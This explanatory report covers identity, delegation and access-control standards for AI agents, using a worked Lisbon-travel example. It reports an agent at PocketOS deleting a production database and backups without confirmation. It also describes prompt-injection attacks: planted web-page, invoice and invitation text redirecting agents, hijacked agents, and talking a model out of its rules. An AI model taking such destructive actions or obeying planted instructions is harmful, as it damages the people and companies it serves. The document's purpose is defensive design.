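| Alice's own rights | `diary.read`, `diary.write`, `mail.read`, `expenses.approve`, `travel.search`, `travel.buy` |
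| The expense agent's limit | `diary.read`, `ledger.read`, `travel.search`, `travel.buy` |
| What the expense agent requests for the Lisbon trip | `diary.read`, `mail.read`, `travel.search`, `travel.buy` |
| **Expense agent's effective rights** | `diary.read`, `travel.search`, `travel.buy` |
| The booking agent's limit | `travel.search`, `travel.buy`, `travel.cancel` |
| What the purchase needs | `travel.search`, `travel.buy` |
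| **Booking agent's effective rights** | `travel.search`, `travel.buy` |

The expense agent requests `mail.read` to find the hotel from last year's trip. The request fails because the company does not let this agent read Alice's mail, although Alice may read it herself. The agent may read the company ledger for the finance team, but not while it works for Alice, who lacks that right. The booking agent can cancel trips for other colleagues but not here, because the expense agent had no such right to pass on.

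Let U be Alice's rights, A₁ and A₂ the limits of the two agents, and T₁ and T₂ the needs of their tasks. The expense agent's rights are R₁ = U ∩ A₁ ∩ T₁, and the booking agent's are R₂ = R₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ T₂. An intersection cannot be larger than any of its sets, so the rights cannot grow from one hop to the next. In this example, they shrink from six permissions to three, then to two.

The token that the booking agent presents to the travel portal could look like this:

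```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "aud": "https://travel.company.example",
  "scope": "travel.search travel.buy",
  "iat": 1796116440,
  "exp": 1796116740,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/booking-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/expense-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The authorization server (`iss`, the issuer) signs the whole token. The subject is Alice, and the audience (`aud`) is the travel portal, so the calendar must reject the token. The scope lists the permissions. The two times, given in seconds since the start of 1970, make the token valid from 9:14 to 9:19 UTC on 1 December 2026. The `act` field, short for actor, identifies the booking agent, which is using the token now. Inside it, a second `act` field identifies the expense agent, which handed over the task.

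If a hotel's web page contains planted instructions for the booking agent to read Alice's mail or cancel her colleagues' trips, this token does not allow either action, but the agent can still buy the wrong flight.

A request that covers several services can undo some of this. Jones and colleagues explain that a client requesting several permissions at several services is asking for every permission at every service. If the expense agent requests `read` and `write` for both mail and diary, intending only to read the mail and write to the diary, it has also asked to write mail. Making a separate request for each service avoids the problem.

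### Where the token stops guaranteeing the chain

The token exchange standard does not require the overlap that the example relies on. Jones and colleagues mention that the new token might be narrower than the old one and suggest limiting its scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave the decision to the authorization server's policy and the trust model to each deployment. A badly configured server could give the booking agent all three of its usual permissions, including `travel.cancel`. The token would look correct and would not show the portal that the expense agent never had the right to cancel trips.

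The record of earlier actors has even less force. Jones and colleagues write that prior actors in nested `act` fields "are informational only", and that a service must decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor. Suppose the company discovers at 9:16 that someone has hijacked the expense agent, and suspends it. At 9:17, the portal receives the token above, which lists the expense agent as an earlier actor. Under the standard, the portal may record that name but may not refuse the purchase because of it.

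This rule makes some sense, because the authorization server has already seen the earlier steps and can refuse to issue the token. Services would also have trouble agreeing on what a name three steps back in the chain should mean. But the rule leaves all checking of the chain to the authorization server, at the moment of the exchange.

After the exchange, the old and new tokens have no built-in connection. If Alice cancels the trip at 9:16 and the server revokes her original grant, the booking agent's token may keep working until 9:19. Jones and colleagues say that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but that their protocol does not generally do so. Kasselman and colleagues address this with the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation specification that lets one system notify others that a session has ended or a risk has risen. Their draft does not require services to subscribe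 to these notices, but a service that receives one must stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay.

The standard includes some optional protections. A `may_act` field in Alice's token can list who may act for her, so the authorization server can reject requests from any other agent. The server can also require whoever requests an exchange to prove its identity. Without this check, according to Jones and colleagues, anyone who has stolen one token can trade it for others.

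Several people have since proposed rules for the chain itself. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) notes that token exchange has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending or validating a delegation path. It defines six versions of such rules, which differ in how much of the path a service can see and in whether the path is only declared or also verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, that different types of token have no consistent way to represent an actor. Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF.

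All of this assumes that each agent has its own credential. At the WIMSE group's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, Karthik Rampalli described agents that start sub-agents and let them use the parent's credentials. According to the IETF minutes, every request then looks as if it came from the parent. Two participants replied that existing techniques can help, since a credential tied to a private key is harder to share. According to *WAG* (2026), an individual draft from August, all of a customer's agents end up with the same credential because the person who creates an agent is usually not authorized to issue credentials for it. A delegation chain built on shared credentials would show the same name at every step.

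### What the newer standards add

The sample token is still a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a key pair that the agent creates. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the agent sends a short proof, signed with the private key, that covers the address it is calling and the time. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the private key. In its August post, NIST says this kind of protocol mitigates many cases of token theft. Like other identity controls, DPoP does not stop a hijacked agent, which can sign valid proofs itself.

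The permission `travel.buy` places no limit on the price. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) replace such labels with a structured description of what the agent may do:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "travel_purchase",
  "actions": ["buy"],
  "destination": "Lisbon",
  "max_price": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "900" }
}]
```

With this limit in the token, the portal can refuse a €2,000 fare. The standard provides a format for expressing the limit, but the company has to define what a `travel_purchase` is and program the portal to enforce the limit.

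Transaction Tokens cover what happens inside a service. The travel portal may consist of separate programs for search, payment and invoicing. If they share the booking agent's token, any of them could leak it, and an attacker who finds it in a crash report could start a new purchase at a higher price. Under the draft standard, the portal instead exchanges the incoming token for one that is tied to this purchase and contains its amount and a unique number. Kasselman and colleagues explain that the payment program cannot use that token for another transaction or change the amount. So far, Transaction Tokens work mainly within one trust domain, the set of systems under a common authority, although the minutes of the Vienna meeting record proposals to extend them.

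Alice's company also uses outside services, such as an online expense archive with its own authorization server. With ordinary OAuth, Alice would have to approve the agent separately at each service. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant uses the login she has already completed. The agent sends proof of that login to the company's identity provider, the system through which staff log in. The identity provider returns a signed statement addressed to the archive's authorization server, where the agent exchanges it for an access token. This works only if the archive trusts the company's identity provider. The company's administrators, rather than Alice, decide whether to allow the access, and they can see in one place which agents reach which services. A drawback is that Alice may never see a request to approve.

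SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, creates, updates and removes accounts across services. When Dana leaves, the company's identity provider can use SCIM to close her accounts in every connected application that afternoon. The standard defines records for users and groups, so a company has to extend it to cover agents. If the expense agent had a record with Dana as its owner, her departure could trigger a search for a new owner. SCIM would not find the API key she created by hand, because no central system has a record of it.

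AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, separates the access decision from the service that enforces it. The travel portal sends a decision service a standard request to check whether a subject may perform an action on a resource in the given circumstances, and receives a yes or no. The company can then keep its rules for agents in one place and change them without reprogramming the portal, the calendar and its other services. AuthZEN standardizes how services make these requests, and the quality of the decisions depends on the company's rules.

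### The IETF draft for agents

Kasselman and colleagues call their combined model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). In AIMS, an agent needs an identifier before it can have credentials, and credentials before it can authenticate and obtain authorization. The model also includes monitoring, policy and compliance checks. The first version, from March 2026, had authors from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by July.

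According to the IETF minutes, the responsible area director, Charles Eckel, personally supported the draft at a June meeting but found it unclear whether the WIMSE group's charter listed the work. In July, the IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026) still showed no call for adoption, because the chairs wanted to finish the group's existing documents. WIMSE has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September the IETF's record listed it as replaced by a working-group version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group now works on the text together, but the IETF has not approved it as a standard, and the July version was intended only for "informational" status, which does not set a standard.

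In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, Jeff Lombardo, one of the authors, argues that agent identity has no standards gap, only an "assembly gap". Companies already have the parts and need to be shown how they fit together. The state of the parts in September 2026 supports this only in part:

| Building block | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Identifies a running program | Published and widely deployed, outside the IETF |
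| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a person grant limited access | Finished IETF standard |
| Token exchange | Trades one token for another | Finished IETF standard |
| DPoP | Makes a stolen token useless without the key | Finished IETF standard |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describe a permission in detail | Finished IETF standard |
| SCIM | Creates and removes accounts | Finished IETF standard, without a record type for agents |
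| AuthZEN | Asks a central service for a decision | OpenID Foundation specification |
| WIMSE tokens and signatures | Prove a program's identity through gateways | IETF drafts |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Describe an agent to a new server | IETF draft |
| Transaction Tokens | Tie a token to one transaction | IETF draft |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Reuses a company login at outside services | IETF draft |
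| AIMS | Combines most of the above for agents | IETF draft, adopted by WIMSE |

The finished standards cover one agent acting for one person within one company. Only drafts cover gateways, outside services and long delegation chains, where agents differ most from older software. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that the existing mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain and a few hops. Some standards therefore seem to be missing, in addition to the work of combining those that exist.

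There is also no standard for turning a request such as "book a trip to Lisbon" into the permissions in T₁, which are one part of the overlap rule. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access, but their draft doesn't cover the method. If the agent's own model does the planning and is hijacked, it can request more access than the task needs, and only Alice's rights and the agent's limit will restrict what it gets.

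The participants in Vienna also disagreed about the draft's starting point, that an agent is a workload. One objected that the draft conflates the two definitions, and another asked to separate them. A third asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret, the OAuth equivalent of a username and password, is a workload. If Alice buys an agent as an online service, her company cannot run SPIRE on the supplier's machines, so it depends on the supplier to identify the program. The supplier may offer only a client ID and a secret.

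## What do the industry frameworks recommend?

A company that has implemented OAuth, SPIFFE and token exchange still has to decide how long a token should last, which agents need a person's approval, and who may create a new agent. Four industry frameworks offer advice on such choices. The OpenID Foundation, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, each wrote one. The analyst firm KuppingerCole wrote the fourth on commission from a company that sells login software. All four recommend giving agents their own identities, but they differ on how much of a company's existing IAM can stay.

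### The OpenID Foundation on what works today

South prepared the OpenID Foundation's white paper with the foundation's community group on AI identity, Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, and outside reviewers. The paper is for people who build agents, companies that deploy them, and makers of consumer products.

In South's view, existing standards are enough when one agent uses several tools within one trust domain while its user waits for the result. For example, an office assistant might look up a customer in the sales database, update a project plan and fetch a document from the company's knowledge base. All three tools rely on the same identity provider and rules, and administrators manage consent in one place. The OpenID Foundation's announcement of the paper, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), adds that this works "only because today's agents remain relatively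 simple".

For an agent like the office assistant, South recommends measures that IT departments already use for staff and ordinary programs. The company should use OAuth 2.1 instead of a home-made login scheme, create and remove agents' accounts through SCIM, and log every decision about access. The agent's permissions should also fit the people who will read its output. For example, the finance chief's agent in the chat channel should draw only on data that everyone in the channel may see. South lists shared agents among the open problems and expects that enforcing this limit with finer-grained rules will get complicated.

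South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing the agent. Suppose the security team at Alice's company finds that someone has hijacked the expense agent and revokes its token. The agent's registration still exists, and the calendar and the travel portal still trust it, so an attacker may be able to get back in. South therefore wants the identity provider to delete the agent's record, tell every connected service to do the same, and hand the agent's files to a new owner or destroy them.

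### Problems the foundation calls unsolved

Proving an agent's authority is harder when the agent leaves the company's own systems. Take a financial adviser agent that needs data from a customer's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. The three firms have no common identity provider, so the investment platform needs other proof that the customer gave the agent authority at the bank. SPIFFE does not provide that proof, because the platform cannot inspect the machine the agent runs on. South sees several possible solutions. The agent could exchange its token from the bank for one that the platform accepts and that still names the customer, and the IETF has a draft for this kind of exchange. Or the agent could carry a verifiable credential that states what the customer delegated.

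Long chains of agents require a choice between control and speed. With token exchange, the expense agent asks a central server for a narrower token each time it passes on part of a job. This takes time, but the server can refuse. Two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, instead let the holder narrow a token directly. The expense agent could take a token that allows purchases up to €900, add the condition "hotels only, up to €300", and give the result to the booking agent without contacting anyone. The booking agent can add conditions but cannot remove any. However, no server has a list of the copies, so if Alice cancels the trip, nobody can be sure of revoking them all.

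South therefore suggests limiting how many times a token can be used, as well as how long it lasts. A fast agent can make hundreds of calls in seconds, so a five-minute limit does little to contain a hijacked agent. A token that works for three purchases of up to €300 each caps the loss at €900. South does not explain who would keep the count. If several hotel chains accept the same token, each would need to know how many times the others had accepted it.

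Agents also act too fast for a person to approve each request. In another of South's cases, a marketing analyst tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of calls that pause campaigns, change bids and move money. No one can read that many requests, and people who try soon approve them without thinking. South proposes that the advertising service enforce preset limits, such as a maximum budget. For less technical users, an AI system could translate a plain instruction into exact permissions, which would hold even if the agent misunderstood the instruction. But the system that writes the permissions can also misunderstand the instruction, and a user who approves only the plain sentence would not notice.

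South also warns that the long-lived identity an agent needs for a task of several weeks is an attractive target, because an attacker who steals it can use it in several company systems for as long as it exists. Agents that operate a browser pose a harder problem, which South lists among the challenges but leaves out of the main analysis. If the expense agent buys the ticket through the airline's website in Alice's browser, the airline receives no token that names the agent, so the purchase appears to come from Alice herself.

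South supports these points mostly by argument. The six use cases are hypothetical, and most of the 22 references are technical specifications or drafts. WorkOS helped test the ideas, but South reports no test results. The OpenID Foundation also develops several of the specifications that South recommends, including CIBA, the Shared Signals Framework and AuthZEN, so it has an interest in seeing more standards. The text of the token-exchange standard does support South, at least on revocation.

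### The Coalition for Secure AI's nine imperatives

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has the most detailed instructions for companies that start with agents inside their own systems, as most will. It addresses heads of security, system architects, and the engineers who build and run the software. Its main sponsors in 2025 included Google, IBM, Microsoft and security vendors such as Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Zscaler (Journal of Cyber Policy, *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles*). CoSAI states its position in *Who's Minding the Agent?* (2026), a summary for general readers: "This is an extension problem, not a rip-and-replace problem." Extending existing identity systems spares companies the cost of a second one. It also suits Microsoft, which sells one of the systems that would stay in place.

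The coalition condenses its advice into nine imperatives. A MUST marks a requirement and a SHOULD marks a recommendation.

| Imperative | Strength | What it means for the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat agents as first-class identities | MUST | The agent has its own account, separate from Alice's |
| 2. Eliminate standing privilege | SHOULD | It has no permanent access to diaries and gets access for one task at a time |
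| 3. Separate the agent's rights from delegated rights | MUST | Tokens and logs show whether it acts for itself or for Alice |
| 4. Bind identity to the exact code and model | Only where a task demands higher assurance | An altered copy of the agent loses access |
| 5. Enforce at every hop | MUST | The travel portal checks each request, even if a gateway has already done so |
| 6. Prove control on demand | MUST | The company can reconstruct from its logs who bought the ticket |
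| 7. Reuse existing IAM | SHOULD | The agent's account sits in the same directory as Alice's |
| 8. Use gateways as boundaries | SHOULD | A gateway keeps the agent's token and passes on a narrower one |
| 9. Align with zero trust and regulation | SHOULD | Passing one check earns the agent no trust at the next |

How strictly a company applies them depends on what the agent can do and what it can access. The coalition divides agents into four groups and wants the company to register and monitor every agent.

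| | Harmless data | Sensitive data or systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple agent** | A bot that answers common questions: a narrow, short-lived account and basic logs | An agent that only reads sensitive data: checks on the machine it runs on, and access for one task at a time |
| **Agent that plans several steps** | Internal automation: short-lived tokens, and alerts for unusual access | Payments, system administration or personal data: all the controls, including a person's approval |

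Alice's expense agent plans its own steps and spends money, so it belongs in the bottom right-hand box, where short-lived credentials become a MUST. If a gateway guarding a highly capable agent breaks down, it also has to refuse requests, and the company needs a fallback, such as stopping the agent or having people approve its actions.

### Delegation and credentials in the coalition's design

CoSAI's guidance on delegation settles one of the questions that the token-exchange standard leaves to each server's settings. An agent must never pass on more authority than the person it acts for has, and it should pass on less at each hop. The company should also set a maximum length for the delegation chains it controls. CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026, the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* (2026) adds that a service must never forward a token it received from a caller, and should exchange it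 at every boundary between systems.

The CoSAI framework says that revoking a delegation SHOULD also invalidate all delegations further down the chain, which makes this a recommendation rather than a requirement. It depends on a central revocation service or on notices between systems, so a company that only installs token exchange will not get it. CoSAI's summary overstates this by describing the invalidation as automatic.

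The fourth imperative guards against an attacker who replaces the agent's model and keeps its credentials. The company signs a manifest, which lists a fingerprint of the agent's code, the model and its version. When the agent runs, a checking service compares what the machine has loaded with the manifest. If they differ, the service blocks the agent from high-impact actions and triggers a revocation. The check would also catch some of what Kantara calls identity drift, because a colleague who upgrades the model needs a new signed manifest. It does nothing against planted instructions, which leave the code and the model unchanged. The check is also hard to apply to a model rented over the internet, since the company has no model file to inspect, and the coalition does not explain what to do in that case.

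An invoice agent serves as the coalition's worked example. An analyst in accounts payable logs in, and the agent receives a token that names them both and allows it to view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres. The agent can read purchase orders but not change them. A sample rule lets it pay only if all of these hold:

- the agent has the role of invoice agent, and the user is an accounts-payable analyst
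- the amount is at most 5,000
- the supplier is on the approved list
- the risk score is below 70

If hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay 4,000 to a stranger, the payment fails because the stranger is not on the approved list and the agent cannot add names to it. But ten payments of 4,000 to an approved supplier would all satisfy the limit, which applies to each payment separately. Stopping them depends on the risk score, for which the coalition gives no formula, or on monitoring that detects the sudden rise in payments. The security team could then narrow the agent's credentials or require a person to approve each payment.

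### Audit, and the order in which to adopt the controls

"Prove control on demand" means that a company can show from its records which agents were active at a given time, what permissions they had then, which agent and user were behind each action, and which policy justified it. The logs must be tamper-evident and accompanied by a register that lists every agent with its owner, version and status.

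The coalition suggests three phases:

1. **Visibility.** The company finds and registers all its agents, gets rid of shared accounts, and starts to log what agents do.
2. **Contextual access.** Riskier agents get short-lived tokens, and decisions about access take account of what the agent is trying to do.
3. **Full control.** Delegation works across organizations, systems re-evaluate permissions continuously, people approve critical actions, and software automatically detects new or changed agents.

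The coalition expects every agent to be in the identity system after phase 1. That looks optimistic, because automatic detection comes only in phase 3. Until then, someone has to know about an agent to register it, and people tend to forget agents like Dana's, which uses a key she made by hand.

The advice on shared accounts is also inconsistent. Phase 1 eliminates them, but the coalition's guidance on setting up agents allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one service account with a group label, as long as secure hardware protects the keys. The log would then show only the crew, and an investigator would have to identify the individual agent some other way.

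The coalition leaves out how companies train models, how they filter harmful content, and wider AI governance. It cites three internet standards, two NIST publications, the EU AI Act and its own guidance on MCP. None of these seven documents reports an incident or a trial of the recommended controls. The coalition names no company in the failures it describes, such as the invoice agent that pays fraudsters, although it says businesses already face failures of these kinds. Its post on MCP names one case, the Asana flaw that could expose one customer's data to another, and attributes it to the kind of mistake that token exchange is supposed to prevent.

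### The Cloud Security Alliance's replacement

Seven months earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance took the opposite view in *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (2025), arguing that adapting existing protocols is insufficient and that agents need a purpose-built system. The system is meant for thousands of agents that appear and vanish within minutes, start other agents, and deal with agents from other firms. The paper is intended for identity specialists, security architects, AI teams and compliance officers. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, acknowledge five companies as "ambassadors" for AI safety, including Microsoft, Deloitte and the security vendors Endor Labs and Reco, but do not say whether any of the companies paid for the work.

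Much of the Alliance's case against existing protocols concerns basic OAuth. The Alliance objects that OAuth permissions are too coarse to express "all photos from last week", that anyone can use a stolen token, and that OAuth has no native way for one agent to delegate to another. Rich Authorization Requests, DPoP and token exchange address these three points, and all three were finished standards when the paper came out. The Alliance does mention token exchange, and rightly complains that it gives no clear, auditable record of a long delegation chain. But part of the paper is about improving OAuth, and the Alliance's own design includes OAuth extensions for agents, so the design replaces less than the Alliance suggests.

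Its new parts work as follows in the Alliance's example, in which one agent needs another to analyse financial risk:

1. Each agent gets a decentralized identifier, such as `did:example:agent123`. The identifier leads to a document that contains the agent's public key, and the agent proves its identity by signing with the matching private key. No single company needs to control all the identifiers.
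2. Organizations issue verifiable credentials to the agent. The personnel department confirms its role as a risk analyst, for instance, and the audit department confirms that it complies with rules on financial reporting.
3. The agent that needs help searches the Agent Name Service, a directory similar to the one that translates web addresses. It searches by skill, version and required credentials. The directory returns the identifier and address of a suitable agent.
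4. When the risk analyst asks for sales figures, a policy service checks its credentials, and checks that the identity document lists the tool and the type of data it wants to use.

Alice's expense agent could find a booking agent this way even if no one at the company had heard of that agent. But the credentials are only as trustworthy as their issuers. The Alliance leaves open who may certify which skills, how to settle a dispute over a name in the directory, and who is liable when a certified agent does damage.

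### Access for one job

The Alliance's most practical proposal, just-in-time access, does not depend on the new identifiers. It replaces standing access, which an agent has whether or not it has work to do, with a permission that a trusted system issues for a single job and that then expires. In the Alliance's example, a workflow program starts a temporary agent to transform a batch of data and gives it a credential that works from 14:30 to 14:45. The credential specifies the agent, the one copy of the tool it may use, the one action it may take, the job number, and where it may read the input and write the result. The tool's gatekeeper software checks these details before it lets the job run. A hijacked agent can still spoil this batch, but it can't read a different one or use the credential after 14:45.

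A system can also have the agent declare its purpose. The Coalition for Secure AI allows a token to carry a statement of intent such as "process_invoice", which a policy can use to permit reading and block writing. A declared purpose is weak evidence when it comes from the agent's own model, because a hijacked model can output whatever purpose the policy accepts. The evidence is stronger when a separate program supplies the purpose, as the workflow program does here, or when the service can compare the purpose with the action the agent requests.

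The Alliance's draft governance framework of March 2026 also uses just-in-time access, granted for a declared purpose and a limited period. Its evidence includes two Cloud Security Alliance surveys that vendors commissioned. Strata Identity paid for one and Oasis Security for the other, according to Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released*.

### Cutting off an agent everywhere at once

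The 2025 design also addresses the revocation problem. A central service, the Session Authority, keeps a shared record of every active agent session. When the company wants to stop an agent, the authority marks its session as ended. Small programs in front of each service check that record and drop the agent's connections, whichever protocol the agent uses. In the Lisbon example, the booking agent would lose access at 9:16, when Alice cancelled, instead of at 9:19, when its token expired.

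The drawback is that a design the Alliance presents as decentralized has a central component. The agent's controller holds the keys to the agent's identity, but the Session Authority can still shut the agent out. Every service needs the extra program, and a failure of the shared record could affect all of them. The Alliance notes that the Shared Signals Framework could do part of the job.

A table in the paper rates how well different set-ups suit different users. For agents inside one company, such as Alice's employer, even the Alliance rates a centralized system as highly suitable and a decentralized one as poorly suited. For groups of companies that work together, it gives the best rating to a federation, in which each company runs its own system and accepts identities from the others.

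The Alliance proposes performance measures, such as the time it takes to revoke an agent's access everywhere, but gives no results for any part of its new system. It leaves for future work testing its ledgers and session records under realistic loads, storing agents' private keys safely, and formally proving that its protocols are secure. The published demonstration software shows that parts of the system can be built, but not that it can handle millions of sessions. At least nine of the paper's references are self-citations. For the scale of the problem, the Alliance relies on figures from companies with products to sell, such as a benchmark from Okta, a login-software company, in which AI workloads made 148 times as many authentication requests per hour as people.

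### KuppingerCole and permissions that combine

Ping Identity (2026) commissioned KuppingerCole's *From AI Agents to Trusted Digital Workers* and says its own products are designed to align with it. Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM* lists the blueprint's four pillars: registering agents and managing them until retirement, authorization at several levels, governance and oversight, and audit records that show where each action came from. KuppingerCole is most concerned about an agent combining legitimate permissions into an action that nobody approved. For example, a support agent may need to read customer records and send email, but with both permissions it can send the records to an outsider. OWASP's catalogue of threats had already described this problem, although Ping Identity calls it a new class of risk. The Coalition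 for Secure AI offers a partial remedy, a policy that marks an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data and keeps it away from outside services until someone clears the mark. Applied strictly, this policy would also stop Alice's expense agent from contacting the airline after it had read her diary.

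## What do government bodies recommend?

NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber security agencies in four other countries have published advice on agent identity, which private companies are not required to follow. Much of it matches what the industry groups recommend, such as giving every agent its own identity and replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones. The governments also warn against using agents for sensitive work for now, and they plan to build example systems in a public laboratory. Vendors are less likely to do either.

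Since September 2026, federal agencies have called agents like Alice's expense agent "SI" (super intelligence) agents. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of the agent identity project, uses the new term for the same work that its February paper described as AI, so the change does not mean that the agents have become more capable.

### NIST's questions

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 to find out whether NIST should start a project on agent identity and what the project should cover. Most of the paper consists of about thirty questions, a list of candidate standards, and five areas a project might explore, although IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes it as detailing best practices.

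| Area | What NIST wants to achieve | What it would mean for the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Access systems can tell agents from people | The calendar knows that the expense agent is calling, not Alice |
| Authorization | Rules grant rights to agents and enforce them by the agent's identity | The agent can open the diary but not the mail |
| Access delegation | A link between each agent and the user it acts for | The request also names Alice |
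| Logging and transparency | A link between each action and the agent that took it | Finance can find out which agent bought the ticket |
| Tracking data flows | A record of where prompts and data came from | The company knows that an instruction came from an outsider's invitation |

The first four areas extend what companies already do for staff and ordinary programs. The fifth is more unusual and addresses the planted invitation, which the other four do little to stop. Suppose the company's software marks the invitation as outside text when the agent opens it. If the agent then tries to email a passport scan, a rule outside the model can block the email because outside text has entered the session. Like the Coalition for Secure AI's "tainted" mark, this mark is crude. Once the text is in the model, nobody can reliably tell which words led to which action, so the rule will also block some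 emails that Alice did ask for.

The IETF draft for agents also combines most of the candidate standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. Booth and colleagues add Next Generation Access Control, which stores users, resources and rules in one connected graph and can change the rules in response to events. For example, when Alice cancels the trip, the agent could immediately lose its right to buy a ticket.

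Several questions remain hard, including how to protect data that an agent combines. Alice may be allowed to see each colleague's travel dates and each client's name, but a list of who is meeting whom in Lisbon could reveal the secret merger. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should rate the sensitivity of such a combined answer and check that the user may see it. They also ask how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, and how to tie each action to a person's authorization so that the person cannot later deny having authorized it.

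The paper limits the project to agents inside companies, where administrators can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, although NIST may take up public-facing agents later. The project would therefore cover the expense agent's request to the company's own calendar, but it would not help an airline decide whether to trust an agent it has never dealt with.

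NIST has published a summary of the more than 600 responses on a new online hub, and the project now takes comments without a deadline.

### Five habits to drop

NIST drew the topics of its August 2026 post from those responses and from talks with people who work on agents. The post covers five bad practices but doesn't include how many respondents raised each one, so it shows what worries practitioners but not how common each practice is.

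When people share their credentials with agents, it can be unclear who acted. NIST considers this especially serious for payments and health records, where neither side should be able to deny a transaction. Companies can fix the problem with existing protocols because they control their own agents. A shop doesn't control a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared her password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from her. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials for agents that stay bound to a user, but the work is at an early stage. NIST concedes that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also easy.

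NIST's second concern is keys and tokens that stay valid for a long time. Companies often leave them unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. The risk is greater with agents than with older programs, because agents read files as part of their work. If Dana left her API key in a folder that the expense agent can open, the key can end up in the model's input, and planted text could then make the agent reveal it.

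The third is broad access. Moving from API keys to a modern system such as OAuth does not solve this by itself, since a company can still issue a short-lived, well-protected token that gives access to everything. An agent with such a token may try many routes to its goal, and NIST warns that it could delete entire datasets. IT Brew reports such a case from May 2026 at PocketOS, a software company for automotive businesses. An agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

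The fourth is running agents under a person's local account. If Alice installs an agent on her laptop to prepare slides, her company has the usual problems of a borrowed login and also no central record that the agent exists. NIST accepts that people will keep working this way and suggests putting the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where it can run code without reaching the rest. Alice's sandbox could contain the folder with her slides but not her mail or saved passwords.

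The last problem is relying too heavily on human approval. Like South, NIST worries about people who approve requests without thinking. It compares them to the victims of attackers who flood a phone with login requests until its owner approves one. It also warns about a Model Context Protocol feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. An agent can use this feature to ask for a password, which would bring back the first problem.

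A reader's comment on the post raised a problem that dropping all five habits would not solve. A company authorizes an agent at one moment, but the agent may then switch tools, hand work to another agent or find a different route. Each step can be valid even if the steps together depart from what the user originally allowed.

### The ten tenets

Booth published NIST's design tenets on 27 October 2026 with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE. The tenets are meant for companies that deploy agents and bodies that write standards.

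In Biometric Update's summary, the tenets treat every agent as having its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The agent gets minimal, temporary access that the company can revoke, and people step in for higher-stakes actions. The tenets also separate what the agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a tamper-evident record of its actions that it cannot alter.

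The record of who launched Dana's agent would lead an investigator to an engineer who has left. The company would still need a current owner who can say whether the agent should keep running.

NIST's own example of why the tenets must work together is the confused deputy. According to Biometric Update, preventing it takes delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions in combination. Bob, the intern who wants to know when the chief executive will be in Lisbon, can get the date if any one of them is missing:

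- Without delegation, the calendar sees a request from the expense agent alone. The agent may read every diary in the company, so the calendar answers.
- Without least privilege, the request may carry Bob's name, but the agent also holds a key of its own that opens every diary. If the calendar refuses the request, the agent can try again with the key.
- Without policy separation, the rule that keeps Bob out of that diary exists only in the agent's instructions. Bob can try to talk the model out of it, for instance by claiming that the chief executive asked him to book the hotel.
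- Without deterministic decisions, a second AI model might judge each request. Suppose it wrongly allows one in a hundred and its errors are independent. If Bob asks a hundred times, the chance that at least one request succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fixed rule gives him the same refusal every time.

The last two cases help explain NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails are the instructions and filters that steer a model away from unwanted behaviour. They make a bad request less likely to succeed, but a fixed check outside the model can block it entirely.

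The four measures stop Bob because he lacks a right that the calendar can check, so they do not help against the planted invitation.

Companies are meant to apply the tenets according to risk, which depends on what the agent's transactions could cost, where it runs, and which data and tools it can use. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Delegation is one likely gap, because under the finished token-exchange standard, services are supposed to treat earlier agents in a chain as information only. Minimal access is another, because no standard defines how to turn a request such as "book a trip to Lisbon" into a set of permissions.

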